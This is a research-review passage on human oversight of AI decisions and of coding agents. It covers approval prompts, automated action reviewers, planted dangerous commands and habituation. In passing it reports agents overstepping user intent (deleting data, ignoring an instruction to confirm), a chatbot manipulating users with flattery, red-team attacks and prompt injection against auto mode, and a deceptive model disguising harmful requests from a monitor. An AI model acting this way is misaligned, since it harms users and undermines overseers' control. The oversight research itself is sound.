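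The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show which is best. Other evidence favours asking people to answer first, which limited over-reliance in Swaroop and colleagues' experiments. Kokje and colleagues found that holding advice back can also make people reject more good advice.

The averages only weakly support Buçinca and colleagues' conclusion that people liked the effective designs least. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system often averaged 3.6 with cognitive forcing and 3.8 without it, and trust averaged 3.7 and 3.9. Neither difference was statistically significant. People did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. Those who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, but this may only mean that people who trust an AI tend to follow it.

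The designs also seemed to be more helpful for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait and from 3% to 6% among the rest. Only the first increase was statistically significant. When only the choice of ingredient was scored, the two groups improved about equally.

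### Why a slow answer may not mean more scrutiny

The 30-second wait drew on *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019), which found that people could judge an algorithm's accuracy better when it responded slowly. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) describes online and in-person studies in which people made simple visual judgements with an algorithm's advice. When the advice came more slowly, they followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, some said they had used the wait to think about the task and compare their own estimates with the algorithm's.

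This result reflects a better ability to tell good algorithms from bad ones, not just more rejection. But the bank's reviewer has one AI that is usually right, and she needs to spot its occasional mistakes. A wait could teach her that the AI is good overall and make her more willing to accept its mistakes too.

A wait can also change how good the advice seems. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start answering. Those who waited 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did. Many took a longer delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, although some became frustrated or doubted its reliability. The delay didn't noticeably change how they used the chatbot. The study didn't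 test whether people caught errors, but a delay that makes an answer seem more considered could make people less likely to question a faulty one.

Other researchers found the opposite effect on trust. Maastricht University's *A system’s response time and its psychological consequences* describes nine studies with 1,928 people, who thought less of an algorithm's predictions on topics such as sports and sales when it made them slowly. According to *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020), people think prediction is hard for humans but easy for algorithms, so they don't take an algorithm's effort as a sign of quality. They may expect a sales forecast to be instant but good career advice to take a while.

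Buçinca and colleagues told participants that the AI was processing the image during the wait. A bank could instead tell the reviewer that the pause is for her to examine the payment, which would avoid suggesting that the AI is analyzing it carefully.

### More time for doubtful cases

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, showed people the AI's advice immediately but varied how long they had to decide whether to follow it. In their first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class and had to spend exactly 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds on each student. The researchers planted errors by reversing some of the AI's correct predictions. People rejected 48% of these errors with 10 seconds and 67% with 25 seconds, but they disagreed with about 10% of the AI's other predictions regardless of the time given.

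If that 10% counts as the false-alarm rate, d′ rose from about 1.2 to 1.7. These values are approximate because about a quarter of the other predictions were also wrong.

Because reviewers' time is limited, Rastogi and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 479 participants, to test whether it helps to move time from cases where the AI is confident to cases where it isn't. The AI alone was right 60% of the time.

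| | Seconds per student | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| **Equal time** | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| **Random time** | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| **More time when the AI was unsure** | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| **The same, with the AI's confidence shown** | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Shifting time to doubtful cases barely helped people catch the AI's mistakes unless they also knew why they had more time. Even then, they were no more accurate overall than without the AI. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's confidence without the change in timing, so the confidence label may account for most of the improvement in catching mistakes.

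The first experiment may have made extra time look more useful than it is. Its planted errors contradicted evidence in the student's record that had led the AI to the right answer, so participants could spot them with a few more seconds to read the record. The second experiment instead used errors the AI had made itself.

Participants who got more time only on doubtful cases, and didn't know why, agreed with the AI's confident predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the groups with equal or random time. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these participants came to distrust the AI because they spent longest on its weakest predictions.

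### Questions about the AI's plan

Many AI systems now propose a plan before doing a long task, and people can approve a coherent plan as easily as a coherent answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions meant to prevent such easy approval. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which the draft followed.

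One group picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed when it chose that step. Another picked the most important step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it mentioned the planted error.

The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and gave the most accurate feedback. It did significantly better than the "what if" group, but not significantly better than the group with no questions. The "what if" group accepted the most faulty plans, even though people rated its questions as more helpful. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected sound plans or in how demanding they found the tasks.

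The researchers' adjusted analysis contradicts their raw results. After controlling for differences between people and tasks, they report that questions about assumptions more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no questions (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). The order of the four groups is exactly reversed, and the faulty plans appear easier to judge than the sound ones instead of harder. One possible explanation is that the model counted inaccurate feedback as its outcome, which would mean the questions about assumptions helped. As published, the study is not good evidence that these questions work better than asking people to review the plan.

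Making people work out part of the explanation themselves has a similar problem. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, on finding shortest paths and correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the view that people catch more errors when checking is easier, not simply when they have more to do.

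### A reason for every decision

The clearest improvement in telling sound AI suggestions from flawed ones comes from *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). Students in a data science course wrote a short research proposal, and an AI then suggested eight revisions. Four were sound, and four were deliberately flawed: a made-up theory with fake references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and an unsuitable structure. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another group of 64 also had to write a short reason each time.

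| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time for students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median time for other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Students who gave reasons rejected more of the bad advice but no more of the good. Treating the figures as one reviewer's decisions gives a d′ of 0.5 without reasons and 1.3 with them, while c falls only from about 0.6 to 0.4. Giving reasons therefore did more to help students tell bad advice from good than to make them reject suggestions in general. It also took longer, about 37 seconds per suggestion instead of 15 for students who didn't accept everything.

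A third group of 62 students could accept everything with one choice, as in many commercial writing tools, and 32% did so. Among students who had to click on each suggestion, 31% accepted all eight, so the extra clicks didn't make students more selective. Asking for reasons halved the share who accepted everything, although the difference from the group that only clicked on each suggestion was not quite significant (p = 0.068).

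Tao and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of taking longer. Asking for a reason may also hint that some suggestions are bad, but if that had made students generally suspicious, they should have rejected more sound suggestions too, and they didn't. Half of the suggestions were flawed, a much higher share than a reviewer would normally see.

The students had to justify accepting the AI's recommendation as well as rejecting it, so neither choice spared them effort. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people had to type something only when they rejected the AI's figure, and they rejected fewer figures. A bank that asks its reviewers for reasons only when they stop a payment may find that they stop fewer payments.

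Writing doesn't always help. In an experiment described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate their choices, for example by flattering them. People who saw no warning followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations, compared with 53.7% for people who saw a warning during the conversation. Another group that saw the warning and also had to write a reply did not do detectably better than people with no warning. Writing might have distracted them from the chatbot's message, but the researchers didn't measure attention. With 30 people per group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

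Tao's students wrote explanations of their own decision about a particular suggestion, while participants in the second experiment wrote replies to a warning in the middle of a conversation. The second experiment can't show whether the warning helped people tell manipulative recommendations from others, because it scored only the manipulative ones.

### Filling in the form without thinking

People may learn to satisfy any of these requirements without checking anything. A reviewer can look at her phone during the wait, enter "approve" as her first answer every time, or click for the advice before reading the payment.

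Some of Tao's students were already doing something similar within one class. Ten of the 64 who had to give reasons accepted all eight suggestions, in less than half the time the others took. Many of the reasons for accepting flawed suggestions were as thin as "worth adding", and some students gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion. Nearly half of the students in the two main groups said they had used AI to draft their proposal, and a bank reviewer could similarly have a chatbot write her reasons.

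Some students also made the right decision but gave poor reasons for it. Of 24 students who rejected the made-up theory because it was irrelevant or contradicted their argument, 18 didn't mention that it was false or give any other reason. They might have accepted a made-up theory that supported their argument. A manager who counted only rejections would credit them with catching the fabrication.

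Still, requiring reasons improved discrimination, even though many of the reasons were shallow. Whether the improvement would last is unknown. Buçinca's experiment took about 15 minutes, Rastogi's about half an hour and Ghosh's an hour, while Tao's fitted into a class. None followed people into a second session. A bank reviewer might write hundreds of reasons a week, and by the second month she could be writing "matches earlier invoice" with no more thought than she would give to clicking Approve.

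The bank could make it harder to get by with empty reasons. Tao and colleagues suggest prompts that tell people what to examine and what evidence to look for. "Which earlier payment does this match?" would be harder to answer without looking than "Why are you approving this?" Managers could also compare her answers with the records, or plant errors and tell her which ones she missed, since feedback combined with rewards made Shaw and Nave's participants more selective.

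People may also stop using a system that demands too much. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says this typically happens with consumer products and routine decisions, even when the demands would improve users' choices. He thinks professionals in medicine or law may be more willing to accept such demands. The bank's reviewer can't choose another screen, so she is more likely to complete the steps without much thought than to stop using it.

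### Keeping friction for risky cases

One option is to slow people down only when a mistake is likely or costly. In the previous section's example of 1,000 payments, the AI marks 100 as low confidence, and these include 8 of the 10 faulty ones. Suppose asking for a reason raises the reviewer's chance of catching a fault from 35% to 59%, as it did for Tao's students, and takes an extra 22 seconds.

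| | Faults caught | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 3.5 | – |
| Reasons for the 100 low-confidence payments | 5.4 | 37 minutes |
| Reasons for all 1,000 payments | 5.9 | 6.1 hours |

Asking for reasons on a tenth of the payments gives four-fifths of the benefit. The requests might also stay effective for longer because they would remain unusual. But the reviewer could assume that a payment is safe when no reason is requested, and then she would catch fewer of the two faults with high scores. Rastogi's second experiment also shows that sorting cases by confidence can fail to improve overall accuracy.

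The bank could instead ask for a reason whenever a payment is large and hard to recover, which doesn't depend on the AI detecting its own errors. It could also vary the requirement by reviewer. Communications of the ACM describes a system from Buçinca's group at Harvard that uses probing questions to estimate how much someone will rely on the AI, then intervenes more with people who rely on it heavily. That would spare careful reviewers some of the burden, but the people it slows down most may be the ones who least enjoy thinking.

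### With the clock running

Swaroop and colleagues found that requiring a first answer still limited over-reliance when they added a timer, but their participants could answer after time ran out. Rastogi's participants had a fixed period for each case and couldn't finish early, so the period was partly a deadline and partly a compulsory wait. Buçinca, Ghosh and Tao did not test their remedies under a deadline.

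At the bank, a strict deadline could make these remedies reduce scrutiny. A 30-second wait would use up the reviewer's whole countdown, and the students in Tao's study needed about 37 seconds per suggestion when they had to give a reason.

Suppose writing a reason still raises her catch rate from 35% to 59% on the payments she finishes, but some payments, sound and faulty alike, time out and are sent while she is typing. If 20% time out, she catches 47% of all faults. If more than about 41% do, she catches fewer than she did without giving reasons. The bank could stop the countdown while she writes or hold unfinished payments. An operator facing an incoming missile can't do either.

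## Should people approve each action of an AI agent?

A programmer can usually let an AI coding agent wait. Suppose she asks one to fix a bug. The agent reads some files, decides what to change and then stops, because its next step is a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). An approval prompt shows her the command and lets her choose whether to run it. If she approves, the agent runs it, reads the result and picks its next step, which may bring up another prompt a minute later. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network.

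These prompts combine pressures that most experiments study separately. The programmer has few answers besides yes and no, and she may give dozens or hundreds a day, nearly all about harmless commands. There is no countdown, and nothing happens until she answers, so she is approving actions rather than vetoing them before a deadline. But the agent stops working while she reads, and she wants the work finished. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that time pressure was one factor that affected how closely they checked an agent. Nobody seems to have measured how much pressure a waiting agent adds by itself.

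The approval prompt may also give the user very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Uninformative prompts contributed to the damage in 31 reports, and in 80 the user had set the agent to run everything without asking.

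Many people avoid the prompts. Of the 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

### Anthropic's planted commands

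In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people review these prompts. A research company hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions.

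| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers also added little as a second check, catching only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, or about 5%. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change.

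Anthropic doesn't say how often the testers refused safe commands. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If that figure stands in for the testers' false-alarm rate,

d′ = Z(0.136) − Z(0.03) = −1.10 + 1.88 ≈ 0.8

c = −0.5 × (−1.10 − 1.88) ≈ 1.5

This describes a reviewer who can barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones and rarely refuses anything. But the two rates come from different groups, and the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the testers refused 1% of safe commands, their d′ was 1.2, and if they refused 10%, it was 0.2. Some of the refusals in ordinary use were also justified, so not all of the 3% were false alarms.

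If these values are roughly right, telling people to be stricter won't help much. With a d′ of 0.8, a programmer who wanted to catch half of the dangerous commands would have to refuse about 22% of the safe ones. She needs better information about the commands, or something else has to check them.

### Doubts about the comparison

The testers weren't working on their own code, and the commands threatened nothing they cared about. If people check when the benefit outweighs the effort, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, most of these testers had no reason to check. A programmer on her own computer has more at stake and may recognise the name of a folder she needs. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. Even if programmers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss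 59% of them.

The test may also have favored auto mode, whose rules cover many obviously destructive commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a harder test on 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. An earlier version of the automated reviewer missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

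Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes work themselves, so manual sessions may contain more chances to do serious damage. The two modes may also trigger the flagging system at different rates, and an AI model graded the harm.

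Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past auto mode, and auto mode still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 times to hijack the agent through hidden instructions in auto mode, and no attempt succeeded. This is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer.

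### Habituation, or learning that prompts are safe

Habituation, or responding less to something because it keeps recurring, is an old problem in computer security. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises research which found that few people noticed or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that resembled familiar ones. But how well warnings worked depended strongly on their design, not only on repetition.

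A long series of AI-assisted decisions can have a similar effect. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked 47 people to identify the occupations of 50 people from short biographies, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Among participants who did all 50 in one sitting, the fitted trend in acceptance of wrong predictions rose from about 47% to 60%, while time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Their overall agreement with the AI also rose, which implies that they accepted about 81% of right predictions at the start and 89% at the end. If these figures are treated as one reviewer's, d′ (the ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones) stays at about 1, while c (the tendency to accept) rises from about 0.4 to 0.7. Participants became more willing to accept any prediction, with no sign that they got worse at telling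 right from wrong ones.

The same could be true of Anthropic's testers. Their d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2 if they refused 3% of safe commands throughout, but it stayed at 0.9 and only c rose if that rate dropped to 0.5% as they went on. It is also unclear whether each tester saw the dangerous command at a random point. If not, those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

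Breaks didn't reduce over-reliance in Zhang's experiment when other participants did the biographies in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. Many found the repeated sessions annoying, so this was a poor test of rest.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell. The agents' changes didn't get smaller, and reviewers' experience explained the trend better than calendar time did, which counts against the agents simply having improved. But reviewers might have learned which tasks an agent does well and given it more of those. Without knowing which changes were faulty, we can't tell whether the extra approvals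 were mistakes.

A programmer who relaxes after many safe prompts may also be reasoning correctly. Suppose she starts out guessing that 1 command in 20 is dangerous, and gives that guess about as much weight as 20 prompts of experience. After 60 safe prompts, her estimate should be about 1 in 80, or 1.25%, which was the rate below which checking stopped being worthwhile in the earlier cost-benefit example. If this is why she relaxes, a break won't restore her scrutiny, because she will come back with the same estimate. Planting dangerous commands among the prompts might restore it.

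### How often each reviewer blocks safe actions

Auto mode's 89% means little without its false-alarm rate. Anthropic found that the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the safe actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions. The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a fast filter, which alone would have missed only 6.6% of the 52 overeager actions but would have blocked 8.5% of safe ones. The second, slower stage rechecks the actions the filter flags and allows most of them.

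OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that would otherwise have needed a person's permission and caught 90.3% of artificial examples of an agent overstepping.

The best figures for people come from two experiments that measured both wrong approvals and wrong refusals in the same participants. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who didn't work in software supervised a personal assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 participants who reviewed actions one at a time blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1%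 of the necessary actions. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers each used one of four screens to review 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| Reviewer | Bad actions blocked | Safe actions blocked | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, with ordinary users' refusals | 13.6% | 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Hossain's volunteers, ordinary prompt | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Hossain's volunteers, best screen | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
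| Yan's participants | 60% | 6% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude Code's automated reviewer | 83% | 0.4% | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Codex's automated reviewer | 90% | 0.9% | 3.7 | 0.5 |

The rows come from different tests, and the companies measured their own products. The last row also counts every refusal as a false alarm, although some were probably right. Even so, the automated reviewers have high catch rates and raise far fewer false alarms than people do.

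People also do much better in some rows than in others. Anthropic's testers missed most of the clearly dangerous commands, while Hossain's volunteers, using an ordinary prompt, caught nearly half of some much subtler problems. The volunteers were asked to judge requests, half of which were bad. The testers were trying to finish a coding task and saw one bad command among many safe ones, and people usually miss more problems when problems are rare (the low-prevalence effect). So people can review an agent's actions reasonably well, but perhaps not when the review interrupts other work.

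### Automated review or better support for people

The practical case for automated review is that people often don't review actions carefully themselves. A programmer who has turned prompts off gets no review at all, so a reviewer that misses 17% of overeager actions is a large improvement for her. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

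Users are also well placed to catch the remaining errors, because they know what they meant and the reviewer has to guess. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a programmer who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

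Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks for matters that need no judgement, but they want developers and employers to put as much effort into supporting the overseer as into improving the agent. An employer could group related actions so that the overseer reviews them together, and could have her regularly do some of the work without AI so that she keeps the skill to judge it. They also propose that the person who approves an action should not be the one who benefits from getting it done, a condition that a programmer approving her own agent's commands does not meet. They argue that better tools would not be enough, because no interface can make up for a long shift or a reviewer's lack of expertise.

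These proposals have less direct evidence than automated review. Mitchell and colleagues draw most of them from research on older kinds of automation, and few researchers have tested them on people approving an agent's actions. But automated reviewers have a weakness that more testing by their makers may not reveal. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless. They also found that testers could sometimes mislead the reviewer. Yan cites an outside stress test in which automated permission systems missed some problems when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

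The two sides would agree on a compromise in which the automated reviewer clears routine actions and people concentrate on the rest. Whether people would concentrate is less certain. In Yan's experiment, sparing people the routine prompts did not make them more sceptical of the others. A second group, of 44 people, saw only the ten actions that a model had referred to them, including all seven that overstepped. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds in the group that reviewed every action, yet they approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40%. Some of these approvals probably reflected preference, as most people in both groups were happy for the assistant to phone the airport unasked. Without that action, the figures are 40% and 32%. The prompts didn't include the reason for the referral, which might have helped.

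### Approving a plan instead of each step

A programmer could approve the agent's plan once and let it carry out the steps. Anthropic takes the 39% rejection rate for plans as a sign that people examine plans more closely than commands. But the option to reject a plan is labelled "No, keep planning" and invites the user to say what should change, so someone who likes the plan but wants to add a test would choose it. To learn whether people catch more faults in plans than in commands, researchers would have to plant faults in both.

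Approving a plan also protects the user only if the agent follows it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. Many treated the plan as an accurate guide to what the agent would do and judged the result by how good the plan had looked. They rarely watched the agent work. Some also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. These habits save time, and the developers mostly gave agents small tasks, where a departure from the plan would do limited damage. On a longer task, the agent may improvise when it meets a problem the plan didn't cover.

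A reviewer who checks each step separately can also miss the problem. In one of Hossain's examples, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. To see that the request breaks the user's rule, the reviewer has to know what went into the file several steps earlier.

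A better arrangement might be for people to approve the plan and for software to check every later action against it. Nobody appears to have tested exactly this, but Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that compares actions with the user's original restrictions. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without that comparison, it detected only 30 and raised three times as many false alarms.

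### A design for 200 prompts a day

Suppose the programmer's agent generates 200 prompts a day. If she spends 45 seconds reviewing each one properly, she needs two and a half hours. Forty-five seconds is realistic, because Hossain's volunteers typically took 33 to 39 seconds when the screen gave them enough evidence to judge a request. Few employers would pay for that much review, and few programmers would keep it up.

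The design below spends about half an hour of her time instead.

| Choice | Proposal | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| **Who reviews** | An automated reviewer checks everything; the programmer also approves about ten listed actions a day | The reviewers, yes, mostly by their makers; this division of work, no |
| **If nobody answers** | The action doesn't run, and the agent turns to other work | Not for coding agents |
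| **Possible answers** | Yes, once; yes, within stated limits; no, find another way; no, abandon this approach | Limited permissions, in one small study; the others, no |
| **Evidence shown** | Her own instruction, the exact action and its combined effect, from a record the agent can't edit | Yes, with 80 people |
| **Check on scrutiny** | One planted dangerous action a day | As a measurement, yes; as a daily routine for approving agents' actions, no |

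#### Which actions need a person

Her list should contain actions that would do serious damage and be hard to undo, such as changing a live system, deleting data outside the project, spending money or sending private files elsewhere. Edits inside the project can go ahead without a prompt, since she can inspect them together afterwards and restore the old version. The automated reviewer handles the rest. Trębacz and colleagues report that in a typical sample from inside OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval. The reviewer refused seven of these, and the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases, leaving three for the user. At that rate, 200 prompts a day would become about one.

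To see what her half hour achieves, suppose that 1% of the prompts are dangerous, or 200 in 100 working days, and that her list includes half of the dangerous actions the automated reviewer misses.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions that run, of 200 | Her time per day |
|---|---|---|
| She clicks through every prompt | 173 | A few minutes |
| She reads every prompt, with good evidence | 48 | 2.5 hours |
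| Automated reviewer alone | 34 | About a minute |
| Automated reviewer, and she reads her ten | 21 | 30 minutes |
| Automated reviewer, and she clicks through her ten | 33 | A minute or two |

The catch rates come from the tests above, which differed in difficulty, so only the rough pattern matters. The last row assumes that a person catches 5% of auto mode's misses, as Anthropic's testers did. Adding a person to the automated reviewer prevents 13 more dangerous actions if she reads the prompts and one more if she doesn't, so the rest of the design focuses on those ten prompts.

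Software has to enforce the list. Yan recounts how an AI safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email anyway. Claude Code's automated reviewer treats a sentence such as "don't push" as a boundary, but Anthropic warns that the boundary can be lost if the system shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Claude Code also lets users write fixed rules that force a prompt for particular commands, and these rules don't have this problem. Without them, the automated reviewer decides on most of the actions that would be on the list.

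#### If nobody answers

If an action is hard to undo and nobody answers the agent's request for approval, the agent should not take it. Waiting rarely does harm in programming, and the agent can work on something else in the meantime. An exception is a sequence of steps that would leave a system broken if it stopped halfway, such as moving a database. The agent should ask before starting such a sequence and have a way to reverse the completed steps if something goes wrong.

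Claude Code mostly works this way. If the automated reviewer fails to reach a verdict, the action doesn't run. In unattended sessions, the software refuses actions that need approval unless a rule or another program allows them. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user then has to judge an agent that has just been refused several times, so the prompt should include the reviewer's reasons. For actions that are easy to undo, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, but hasn't tested it.

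#### Answers besides yes and no

A permission with limits lets the programmer avoid repeated prompts without giving up control. She might allow the agent to send test results to one colleague but still see a prompt if it tried to write to anyone else. *Options, Not Clicks* tested software that attaches such a boundary to every "Always Allow". People used the option more often, and each permission covered less than an unlimited one. The study had only 16 participants, and its evidence that people will accept limited permissions is stronger than its evidence that they catch more faults. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, which is broader.

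People should also have two ways to refuse. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing a rejected action from a rejected approach. If the programmer refuses one command for deleting old records, the agent may look for another command that deletes them. That helps if she objected only to the command, but it is dangerous if she wanted to keep the records. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when Codex's automated reviewer refuses an action, the agent must find a substantially safer path or stop and ask. This instruction is sensible, but the agent still decides what counts as safer.

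Letting users set rules in advance is less useful than it sounds if "ask me" is an option. In a third group in Yan's experiment, 35 people set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed each action individually. The reason isn't clear, since this group saw prompts only for the categories they had set to "ask".

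#### Evidence the agent didn't write

The approval prompt should not rely on the agent's description of what it is doing. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its automated reviewer so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action, and a person may be just as easy to persuade. Anthropic also found that the reviewer did worse on overeager actions when it was given those messages and the results of earlier actions.

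Hossain and colleagues tested what to show instead, using four screens that each gave more information than the last. The information came from a record that the agent couldn't alter.

| Screen | Bad requests approved | Safe requests approved | d′ | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
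| Details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

Better evidence made people stricter and also better at telling good requests from bad ones. Most of the gain came from simply showing people the facts. The last screen adds a sentence saying, for example, that the attachment contains the full invoice records and is about to go to the auditor. This seemed to help further, but the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. It didn't help with violations that passed through several files, where people approved 7 of 30 bad requests on each screen. The sentence could also mislead people if the monitor gets it wrong, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether they would notice.

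#### Planted tests

One planted action a day gives the programmer about 20 tests a month. The software should follow Anthropic's method and change only the text of the prompt, so that a mistake does no harm, and then tell her immediately whether she caught the planted action. If she catches 15 of the 20 and refuses 10 of 200 sound actions, her d′ is about 2.3 and her c about 0.5. Twenty tests give only a rough estimate, since the result would fit a true catch rate anywhere between 53% and 89%. But they would quickly show whether she was catching three-quarters of the dangerous actions or one in seven.

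The tests will also change the behaviour they measure. With one planted test in every 11 prompts, the reviewer will probably become stricter, as labellers did in Epping and colleagues' experiment. That is an advantage on a short list of irreversible actions, but it would be a nuisance across all 200 prompts.

Mitchell and colleagues would also watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easier to collect than planted tests but can't replace them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all of these measures are a form of workplace surveillance. If an employer uses the scores to judge reviewers' performance, reviewers may learn to recognise the planted tests instead of examining the actions.

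## Can hurried judges supervise AI that knows more than they do?

Given enough time, a programmer can usually find out what a shell command does, but someone judging an AI's answer about surgery or contract law may be unable to tell whether it is right, however long she looks at it. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they can't fully check themselves. Most still end with a person choosing between two answers, often within minutes.

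Raters' mistakes also spread further than a bank reviewer's. If a reviewer misses a fraud, the bank loses one payment, but developers train models on raters' verdicts, so a mistake that many raters share can teach a model to keep making it.

### Where people's verdicts enter

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters typically see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, which is called pairwise comparison. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. They then train the AI to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

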